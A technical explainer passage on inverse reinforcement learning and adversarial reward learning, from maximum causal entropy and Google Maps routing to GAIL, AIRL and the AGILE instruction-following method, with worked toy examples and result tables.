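Suppose an expert can take a safe option worth 3, or a gamble that pays 5 or 0 with equal probability and so is worth 2.5 on average. The 2008 formula gives the safe option a weight of e³ ≈ 20.1 and the gamble ½e⁵ + ½e⁰ ≈ 74.7, so it predicts that the expert will gamble 79 per cent of the time. The formula averages the exponentials of the payoffs, so the win counts far more than the loss, as if the expert could choose to win. This also distorts the learned reward. If a real expert gambles 38 per cent of the time, a learner that uses this formula and knows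 the payoffs of 3 and 0 will infer that winning is worth 3.15 instead of 5.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing what the model maximises. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, so the 2008 model gains by heading for unpredictable places. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this the "bonus entropy". Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent knows when it acts:

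maximise Σ γᵗ H(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the same feature constraints

H(aₜ | sₜ) is the average entropy of the agent's choice at step t. The solution is a softened version of the usual equations for the best policy:

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a))

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′), summed over the next states s′

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation. If a maximum replaced the log of summed exponentials, they would describe a perfect agent. The model now takes the average before the exponential, so the gamble gets a weight of exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2 and the model gambles 38 per cent of the time. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 forms are identical when each action has only one possible outcome.

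The learning loop stays the same. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation, the forward pass counts visits, and the gradient is still the expert's counts minus the model's. The resulting policy differs from the one in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning because Q_soft accounts for the agent's later randomness, whereas the ordinary Q is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the current step. The difference is small in the three-state world. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 in C, the agent goes right 67, 85 and 74 per cent of the time in A, B and C under Q_soft, compared with 69, 85 and 71 per cent under the ordinary Q.

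Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They recorded five flights of 100 steps each from a hovering controller with noise added to its actions, then learned a cost function from them. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy method learned a cost function whose best controller flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The noise in this test was random error, which gave an advantage to a method that treats deviations as random error.

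Gleave and Toyer show that, with unlimited data, matching features is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. In the second form, a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that on finite data the two problems are equivalent only if the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, feature matching is still convex, so it has no false optima, but maximising the probability of the actions can become non-convex. They also prove that for feature-based rewards the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many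 demonstrations.

### What the noise stands for

Economists had reached the same equations by starting from the assumption that people never make mistakes. In the dynamic discrete choice model that John Rust published in 1987, each action a brings the reward r(s, a) plus a private shock ε(a), which the person sees and the researcher does not. The person always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), but the choice looks random to the researcher, who can't see the shocks.

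If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability that a given action has the highest value is exactly the softmax formula. The expected value of the best option is the log of the summed exponentials, which gives the soft Bellman equation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the same reward produces the same distribution of behaviour in both models once they use the same scale, so we can't tell which model is right from a record of states and actions, however long it is.

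In B, the expert goes left about 15 per cent of the time. Gleave and Toyer treat such departures as random mistakes. Rust attributes them to something the person wanted that the researcher could not see, and *Navigate Like a Cabbie* similarly attributes the remaining variation in drivers' routes to influences missing from the model. Taken literally, the entropy term means that the expert likes randomness. Rawat and Rust find this hard to justify, since people care about results, not how unpredictable their own policy is. They also cite work by Matejka and McKay in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is better.

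These readings disagree about how to help someone. If left turns are mistakes, a machine that acts for the expert should always go right. If they respond to private shocks, the expert was correct to go left each time. With later values held fixed, being free to choose is then worth log(e⁹ + e⁷·²⁹) ≈ 9.17 on average, while a machine that always goes right delivers 9. Anyone who uses the learned reward has to choose a reading on other grounds. (People's errors can also be systematic, which a softmax rule cannot represent.)

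### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 method grew out of an attempt to predict how taxi drivers choose routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used GPS to record more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Only the destination changed from trip to trip, so they could learn one set of weights from all the drivers.

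They then gave each model the start and end of 7,403 trips it had not seen and compared its route with the driver's:

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on single actions, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

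Allowing for noise helped more than moving from actions to paths, which added only about one percentage point. Better features made a larger difference. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustment for each road segment, and raised the shared distance to 82.6 per cent. However, it trained on 80 per cent of the trips and the first study on 20 per cent, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

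### Google Maps

Rawat and Rust's Google Maps figures come from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), where "route quality" is the share of trips where the model's best route exactly matches the traveller's. For driving worldwide, that share rose from about 43 per cent with the baseline, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties, to about 50 per cent, a relative increase of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in selected cities, it rose from about 45 to 56 per cent, a relative increase of 24.1 per cent. The study did not measure whether travellers arrived sooner or were happier with their routes.

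The researchers also ran older methods on driving trips in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 per cent of trips. They tried a simple weighted sum of road features and a reward with a separate parameter for every road segment. The Bayesian method here returns only the most probable reward:

| Method | Weighted features | One parameter per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% |
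| Bayesian, softmax on single actions | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| The new method | 45.5% | 49.3% |

Allowing for noise improved results by almost three percentage points over margin planning when the features were weighted, but all four methods came within a point of each other when every segment had its own parameter. The new method's main advantage is speed. It uses the soft calculation for the first ten steps of a trip and an ordinary route planner for the rest, and it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

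Most of the 360 million parameters are these adjustments to single segments, and some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistake. This improves the routes, but the large reward doesn't mean that drivers especially like that road. Google Maps had probably suggested some of the routes the model learned from, since the trips came from people using the app's navigation.

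## Learning a reward by telling expert behaviour from the agent's

Most early methods need to know the dynamics and have to solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward. This is feasible for Google Maps, where a planner can use a map of every road to work out new routes. It is impractical for a robot arm that pours almonds into a cup, because nobody can write down exactly how the almonds will move, and even with perfect dynamics there would be too many states to plan over. Seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, give 14 numbers, and dividing each number into just ten levels gives 100 trillion states.

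### Guided cost learning

The maximum-entropy method compares what the expert does with what the model predicts, and the prediction takes a sum over all possible paths. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated this sum from paths that the robot had actually tried. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Each path ζ counts with the weight

w(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ)

where R(ζ) is its total reward and q(ζ) is the probability that the robot's current policy produces it. Dividing by q corrects for the policy's habit of trying some paths more often than others.

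In the three-state world, suppose an agent starts in B, makes two random moves and gets a reward of 1 each time it lands in C. All four paths are equally likely. The path that lands in C twice gets a relative weight of 7.39, the one that lands there once gets 2.72, and the other two get 1 each. With enough samples, the weighted average approaches 1.445 visits to C, which is the maximum-entropy model's exact answer. The learner doesn't need a table of the dynamics to compute it.

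Random moves are much less useful in long tasks. An agent that moves at random goes right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never produce the paths that matter most. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the policy while they learn the cost. The robot tries a few motions, the learner updates the cost, and a reinforcement-learning step moves the policy towards motions with a lower cost under the update. This way, the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each cost before updating it.

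A neural network computes the cost from measurements such as the gripper's position and speed, so nobody has to design features. Because the network is so flexible, the method penalises costs that change abruptly along a path or fail to fall steadily as a demonstration proceeds.

They tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by moving the arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The researchers had also tried to write a cost for this task themselves, and the robot cracked a plate while learning from it. This table compares the success rates with those of an earlier method that does not adapt its samples:

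| Task | Earlier method | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The cost function learned for pouring was much less useful than the policy the robot learned along with it. Finn and colleagues explain that, for complex skills, the learned cost function tends to make sense only near the motions the robot has tried. They suggest that in such cases one can keep the policy and discard the cost function.

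### Occupancy measures

If the policy is all that anyone wants, learning a cost may be an unnecessary detour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took this view and looked for a way to skip it. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), summed over the time steps t

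An expert who starts in A and always goes right has an occupancy of 1 for going right in A, 0.9 in B and 8.1 in C, and 0 for going left anywhere. Only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, because dividing the entry for an action by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action in that state.

Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward can be any function of state and action, then inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and training an agent on it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards act as multipliers that enforce the match, so a learner could instead match the occupancies directly. With limited demonstrations, though, an exact match would force the agent to avoid every situation that the demonstrations happen to leave out. Ho and Ermon instead measure the mismatch by how well a classifier can tell the expert's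 behaviour from the agent's.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the agent produces behaviour, and a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Later work trains discriminators on goal pairs as well.) The agent and the discriminator pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

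min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H is the causal entropy of the policy, and λ sets how much randomness counts. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in almost all their experiments. They also define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the agent, which makes no difference to the method. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
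2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the agent's.
3. Use −log(1 − D) as a reward and improve the policy with one small step of reinforcement learning.

The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing alone. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator can be worked out separately for each pair. Maximising ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) gives

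D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

which depends only on the ratio of the two occupancies. If the agent in the three-state world starts in A and moves at random, the best discriminator gives these values:

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Agent's occupancy | D* | Reward, −log(1 − D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 2.18 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| B, right | 0.9 | 1.55 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
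| C, right | 8.1 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Any state, left | 0 | 1.27 to 2.18 | 0 | 0 |

These rewards push the agent towards C and towards going right. Once it always goes right, its occupancies equal the expert's, so D* is one half and the reward is 0.69 for every pair that either of them visits. A new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer C to A.

The intermediate rewards don't reflect the expert's aims well either. In B, the table gives going right a reward of 0.46 and going left 0, because the expert always goes right. The expert's true reward in B is 0 for both, since the expert cares only about being in C. Rawat and Rust point out that occupancies also depend on the environment's dynamics, so a reward built from the ratio of occupancies can fail in a new environment.

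The method copied behaviour well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on each task's true reward. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, it equalled the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the new method on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. The new method needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

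### Recovering a reward from the discriminator

Chelsea Finn and three colleagues proposed a different discriminator, also in 2016, from which a reward can be extracted. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from whole paths to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The learner has access to the agent's policy π, so it only has to train f. When the agent matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere, which now means that exp(f) equals π. So f(s, a) = log π(a | s), which still differs from one action to another.

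The function f also equals the expert's advantage, Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. It works as a reward in the original environment but depends on that environment's dynamics. Suppose an expert in the three-state world follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, and someone then swaps the two controls. Since f is higher for pressing "right" in every state, an agent that maximises it keeps pressing "right" and ends up against the wall in A, just as a cloned policy would.

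Fu and colleagues fixed this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to hold the reward. The rest is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged under the given dynamics. Two neural networks could represent g and h, and the learner trains both by the same classification task as before. For the softly optimal expert, training should end with these numbers:

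| State | f for right | f for left | Shaping h | Reward g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −1.11 | 0 | −1.11 |
| B | −0.16 | −1.90 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| C | −0.30 | −1.34 | 1.94 | −0.11 |

The learned reward g is exactly 1 higher in C than in A or B, so it equals the true reward minus 1.11. After the controls are swapped, an agent trained on g presses "left" and goes to C. The function h equals V_soft, shifted by a constant so that h is zero in A.

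### When the recovery works

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and that h equals the value function plus a constant. The proof requires that the true reward and g depend only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that training reaches the optimum.

To see how the proof works, write u(s) for V_soft(s) − h(s). Setting f equal to the advantage and rearranging gives

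g(s) = R(s) + γu(s′) − u(s)

Since g(s) can't depend on where the agent goes next, u must be the same for every state that can follow s. In the three-state world, A can lead to A or B, so u(A) = u(B). B can lead to A or C, so u(A) = u(C). Therefore u is constant, and g differs from R only by a constant.

The last condition is that such links connect all the states. It fails on a chessboard where every move takes a piece to a square of the other colour. The learner could add 5 to the reward for every black square and subtract 5 from the reward for every white one without changing the expert's behaviour, because all routes alternate between the colours. If the rules later allowed a piece to stay put, an agent with this reward might stay on a black square for ever. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay where it is during training is one way to create the missing links.

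Random dynamics cause a different problem. If an action can lead to two next states, f should be the same for both, since log π(a | s) depends only on the current state and the action. But γh(s′) usually differs between them, so the split form can't fit exactly.

Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. It can change this if the agent is able to end the task, because a positive constant rewards continuing and a negative one penalises it.

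### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested their method in small random worlds with 16 states, where a version in which g depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let g also depend on the action, it became a shaped reward, and an agent trained on it under new dynamics did only slightly better than one acting at random.

In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked. This table gives the average score over five runs:

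| What carries over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward, with new training | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with new training | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from a whole-path discriminator, with new training | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from a whole-path discriminator, with new training | −44.8 |
| Policy from generative adversarial imitation learning | −58.8 |

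With the reward from Fu and colleagues' method, the ant learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its hind legs. With the alternatives, it did not move forwards at all. The imitation policy had no further training on the new body, because its method leaves no reward to train on. The learned reward captured something about moving forwards, but the ant trained on it scored only about 41 per cent of what it scored when trained on the true reward.

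Leaving actions out of the reward can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, about the same as the expert's 1,811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. A reward that ignores actions cannot, for instance, penalise the agent for effort.

The learned reward can also stop penalising mistakes that earlier versions of the agent made, because the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current agent. A new agent trained from scratch will make those mistakes again. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 rounds. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that this kind of training may fail to converge or settle on a poor solution.

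### Rewards that depend on actions

Many rewards depend on actions, as when buying something costs money. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on both state and action, and builds the shaping term from empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next.

*Deep PQR* (2020) also allows random dynamics. It assumes that each state has an "anchor" action whose reward is already known, such as doing nothing. If this reward is zero, then

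V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, anchor]

There is one such equation for each state, so the learner can solve for V and then calculate the reward of every other action:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]

The paper proves that this method recovers the true reward uniquely when the dynamics are known and the assumption about the anchor is right. It uses adversarial training only to estimate the expert's policy.

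In 2026 Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang used an anchor to study readers of serialised fiction. Their abstract, in Lee's *Selected Abstracts*, describes 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. Readers could pay for the next episode, wait for free access or leave the series. According to Rawat and Rust, the researchers set the reward for leaving to zero and set h to zero in the permanent state that follows.

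With these two anchors, f for leaving reduces to −h(s), and therefore h(s) = −log π(leave | s). The share of readers who leave at an episode gives the value of carrying on. Suppose 5 per cent leave at one episode and 60 per cent pay to read on, and the discount factor is 0.9. If 20 per cent leave at the next episode, the reward for paying and reading now is

log 0.6 − 0.9 × 1.61 + 3.00 ≈ 1.04

If only 5 per cent leave at the next episode, the same calculation gives about −0.21. In that case, readers pay mainly to reach what comes later.

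The researchers found two main groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, which together account for nearly all purchases. They used the learned rewards to simulate other pricing schemes. In these simulations, making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones kept people reading and raised revenue. The platform did not test the new prices as part of this analysis.

Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and that the model's predictions about new conditions may then fail. For example, if leaving at a cliffhanger is unpleasant in itself, few readers will leave there, and the model will overestimate how much they value reading on.

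## Learning rewards from pairs of instructions and goal states

The methods described so far learn from an expert demonstrating the task, and they usually learn a reward for one task at a time. A robot that takes instructions needs a different reward for every instruction, including some that nobody has demonstrated. In *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a single network to supply all of these rewards, using goal pairs that each contain an instruction and a picture of a state that satisfies it. They called the method AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples).

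### Why instructions are hard to reward

A programmer can write a reward for "find the red tomato" if a simulator tracks where the tomato is. Rewards for "fold the towels", "arrange the flowers" or "set the table" are much harder to write, although most people could easily judge the result.

The reward also has to cover every instruction the agent might receive, so the programmer needs code that works out what each instruction requires and checks whether the world meets it. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that this may be as hard as writing a program that interprets the language directly. Even for simple words, the programmer has to make decisions, such as whether a block in the top-right corner of a grid is "above" a block in the bottom-left corner.

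With AGILE, an expert answers such questions with examples of goal states. Most instructions have many goal states, since a circle of red blocks can stand almost anywhere on a table, and the expert supplies only some of them. The agent also needs instructions and starting states to practise on, but these come without goal states. After training, the agent receives only the instruction and has to reach a goal state.

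Goal pairs contain no actions, so the expert doesn't need a body like the robot's. A person could fold a towel with two hands and use a photograph of the folded towel to train a robot with one arm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes other methods that learn rewards for instructions from full demonstrations, using standard inverse reinforcement learning. The survey gives AGILE as its example for cases where only goal pairs are available.

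### How AGILE works

AGILE trains two neural networks together. The discriminator D(c, s) takes an instruction c and a state s, and estimates the probability that s is a goal state for c. The policy takes the same inputs and chooses an action.

The expert's goal pairs (c, g) serve as the discriminator's positive examples. The states that the agent passes through while trying to follow instructions serve as negative examples. Training the discriminator means minimising

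L = −E_agent[log(1 − D(c, s))] − E_expert[log D(c, g)]

which pushes scores up on the expert's goal states and down on the agent's states. Training the policy means maximising

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(c, sₜ)] + αH(π), where r(c, s) = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

H is the entropy of the policy. The entropy term has a small weight α, 0.01 in the experiments, and keeps the agent trying different actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a state with a score above 0.5, so it does best to get there quickly and stay. In the three-state world, a perfect discriminator for "go to the right-hand end" would score only C above 0.5, so the agent would receive 1 for each step in C, which is the true reward in the earlier examples.

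Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an instruction and a starting state, and let the agent act for a while.
2. Store each state it visits, together with the instruction, in a buffer that holds the latest 100,000 pairs.
3. Draw equal numbers of goal pairs and stored pairs, and adjust the discriminator to separate them better.
4. Use the discriminator's current scores to reward the agent, and improve the policy with a step of reinforcement learning.

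AGILE builds on Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator and a policy also train against each other. Their discriminator covers a single task, but AGILE's also takes the instruction as input, so one agent can learn many tasks. AGILE's discriminator receives states but not actions, unlike theirs, so it rewards the agent for the result rather than for moving as the expert did.

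AGILE also turns the score into a reward of 0 or 1, whereas Ho and Ermon use its logarithm. Bahdanau and colleagues first argued that this change was necessary because log D would give intermediate states arbitrarily low rewards. In a later version of the paper, they corrected the comparison, explaining that the proper equivalent of Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1 − D), which they had not tried but expected to work. They did try D itself as the reward, and thresholds other than 0.5, with similar but slightly worse results.

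One half is still a common dividing line. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on recordings from a teacher policy, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when D is below it. *TAD* describes this reward as measuring likeness to the teacher, not success at the task.

### When success counts as failure

AGILE labels every state the agent visits as a negative example. This is reasonable at first, when the agent almost never succeeds. As the agent improves, more and more of these states are false negatives, meaning goal states labeled as negative examples.

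Suppose an instruction has four correct arrangements of blocks, and the expert's goal pairs show each of them equally often, so each has a share of 0.25. As in Ho and Ermon's method, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this for any contest of this kind.

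If the agent has learned to build one of the four arrangements, its score depends on how much time the agent spends there:

| Share of the agent's states in that arrangement | Score D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0 |

The arrangement is just as correct at 40 per cent as at 10 per cent, but the agent no longer gets a reward for it. The same thing would happen if the agent switched to one of the other three arrangements. If it instead spent a quarter of its time in each of the four, all the scores would eventually reach exactly 0.5, and none would earn a reward.

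Bahdanau and colleagues' remedy uses the ranking of the scores. At 40 per cent, the correct arrangement scores only 0.38, but states that never appear among the goal pairs score 0, so goal states should still rank near the top of the agent's states. Before each update, AGILE discards the highest-scoring states and keeps only a share ρ, called the anticipated negative rate, as negative examples.

For example, suppose an agent reaches a goal state after 10 steps of a 30-step episode and stays there, so that two thirds of the episode's states are goal states. With ρ = 100 per cent, AGILE discards nothing, and two thirds of the negative examples are mislabelled. With ρ = 50 per cent, one third of the remaining examples are mislabelled. With ρ = 25 per cent, none are, provided the ranking is right.

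A low ρ also discards near misses, such as a square with one block out of place, because they closely resemble goal states. The discriminator needs these examples to learn exactly where the boundary between goal states and other states lies. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore recommend choosing ρ separately for each task.

### How much damage false negatives do

Two years later, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) directly measured the harm from false negatives in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key", and trained discriminators on complete demonstrations instead of goal states. In one version, they used the environment's true reward to remove every successful episode from the negative examples. The agent never received that reward, so any improvement had to come from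 cleaner labels.

They also proposed a remedy that doesn't need the true reward, which is to pair each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction chosen at random. An episode in which the agent walks to the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" but almost certainly a failure for "go to the red ball", so it makes a safe negative example. A discriminator might reject some of these mismatched pairs regardless of what the agent did, for instance when there is no red ball in the room. The researchers therefore added a second discriminator that learns to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut off early.

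This table gives success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary labels | Successes removed | Swapped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Removing the successes raised the success rate by at least about 40 percentage points on every task. With 64 times as many demonstrations, the gain was at most 2.5 points, so the wrong labels mattered most when expert data were scarce. Żołna and colleagues describe AGILE's ranking as a heuristic, but they did not compare it with their own remedy. Swapping instructions would also work with goal pairs, but the second discriminator needs full demonstrations.

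Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the loss function instead. They treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture in which an unknown share η are successes. If the successes look like the expert's data, then subtracting them leaves the failures:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all the agent's states − η × loss on the expert's states

Both losses on the right treat the states as negatives. Nobody has to identify individual successes, but this assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's, and they may not. For example, an agent that always builds the same one of four correct arrangements breaks this assumption.

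Xu and Denil tested their loss on a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack objects, with a reward computed from camera images. As training went on, an ordinary discriminator rejected more and more new expert demonstrations, a sign that it had memorised the training demonstrations. With the new loss, the discriminator kept accepting all of them, and the agent learned the lifting task almost as well as the expert. The value of η should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil held it fixed, as Bahdanau and colleagues did with ρ. The discriminator tended to reject everything when η was too low and accept everything when η was too high.

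Not all researchers think the agent's data need such careful treatment. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that the agent performs below the expert's level for the vast majority of training, so its behaviour can serve as a negative signal. This argument is more convincing for an agent that has to match an expert's whole way of moving than for one that can succeed halfway through an episode and stay where it is.

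### Learning what "above" means

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a five-by-five grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent can walk, pick up a block and put it down on an empty square. Both networks receive the whole grid as a small colour picture.

In the first task, the agent has to place itself or a block in a given spatial relation to something else, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. There are 990 possible instructions, written in a formal language rather than English. The researchers defined "north of" as immediately above, and the agent has to learn this from the goal pairs.

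They also programmed the true reward for this task, to compare AGILE with agents trained on it. AGILE reached a success rate of 99.5 per cent. The best agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9 per cent, helped by an extra exercise in predicting when rewards would arrive. Without that exercise, the same reinforcement-learning algorithm learned more slowly from the true reward than AGILE did from examples.

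Bahdanau and colleagues think the discriminator's early mistakes may explain this. During the first 20 million steps, 20 to 50 per cent of its judgements were false positives, which rewarded the agent for states that were not goal states. An agent trained on the true reward gets no reward until it happens to complete an instruction. AGILE's agent can earn rewards early for results that are roughly right, and the standard becomes stricter as the discriminator improves. This would work like a curriculum starting with easy exercises, but the researchers did not test the explanation separately.

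With ρ above 25 per cent, AGILE learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ at 25 per cent, its performance remained stable through all 500 million steps. The discriminator agreed with the true reward up to 99.5 per cent of the time.

At higher values of ρ, the number of wrongly rewarded states increased, while goal states without a reward stayed below 3 per cent of all classifications. This is not the pattern that the four-arrangements example would suggest. It may arise because an agent leaves a state that has stopped giving reward and looks for another that still does, so the errors that remain in its experience are mostly false positives.

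The researchers found the best ρ by comparing success rates, which they measured with the true reward. Someone who uses AGILE because they have no true reward would have to choose ρ another way, perhaps by having people check the results.

AGILE also needed many examples. With 8,000 goal pairs, about eight per instruction, its success rate was 60 per cent. The best results required more than 100,000, or over a hundred per instruction. A computer can produce that many in a grid world, but collecting 100,000 photographs of folded towels and set tables would be a large project.

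Some of the success may come from the networks' design. In most experiments, the researchers built each network from modules, one for each word, connected according to the grammar of the instruction. For "a red circle north of a blue square", the "circle" module passes its output to "red", the "square" module passes its output to "blue", and "north of" combines the two. This design requires instructions with a known structure, but a network that read the instruction one symbol at a time, as it would have to with ordinary English, still reached 97.5 per cent.

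In principle, modules also make it easier to handle new instructions, because a network that has learned "red", "circle" and "north of" separately can combine them in new ways. The 2019 conference version, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, reports that the discriminator rewarded agents accurately even for instructions missing from the expert's examples. These instructions were new combinations of words from the same small vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether the discriminator could handle new words.

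### What to do and how to do it

AGILE's discriminator learns what an instruction requires, and a separate policy network learns how to do it. Bahdanau and colleagues expected the discriminator to transfer better to new conditions than the policy, much as Russell had argued about rewards and policies in general.

To test this, they trained an agent as usual and then made all red squares immovable. Almost every instruction that mentioned a red square was still possible to carry out, for example by bringing the other block to it. But the agent's success rate on these instructions fell from 98 to 52 per cent, because the policy had learned to pick up blocks that now wouldn't move. They then froze the discriminator and trained the policy further in the changed world, using only the discriminator's scores as reward. The success rate rose to 69.3 per cent.

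So the discriminator was still useful after the change, but the agent recovered only a little over a third of what it had lost. It isn't clear why, because there is no comparison with an agent retrained on the true reward. The discriminator may have made mistakes on unfamiliar states, or the policy may have been slow to adjust. The agent retrained on the same episodes used to measure its success, so the result shows how well it can adapt to a change, not how well it would do in the changed world without practice.

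AGILE's discriminator can be reused only because AGILE filters goal states out of the negative examples. If the filter works, the discriminator still separates goal states from other states at the end of training. Ho and Ermon's discriminator, by contrast, is no use to a new agent once training has fully succeeded.

### Arrangements without a written reward

The second task is closer to what the method is meant for. The agent had to arrange four blocks into one of nine patterns, such as a square, a line, a circle or a snake. Some of the pattern names were vague on purpose. "Connected", for example, covers 200 different placements of the blocks. An instruction could also name one of three colours, which made 36 instructions in all. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function and judged the results by eye.

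In half of the episodes, the grid held only the four blocks that the agent needed. In the other half it also held four blocks of another colour, and the instruction said which colour to use. Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points. They selected the one that collected the most reward from its discriminator and examined the final state of 200 of its episodes:

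| Blocks on the grid | Correct arrangements |
|---|---|
| Four | 92% |
| Eight | 24% |
| All episodes | 58% |

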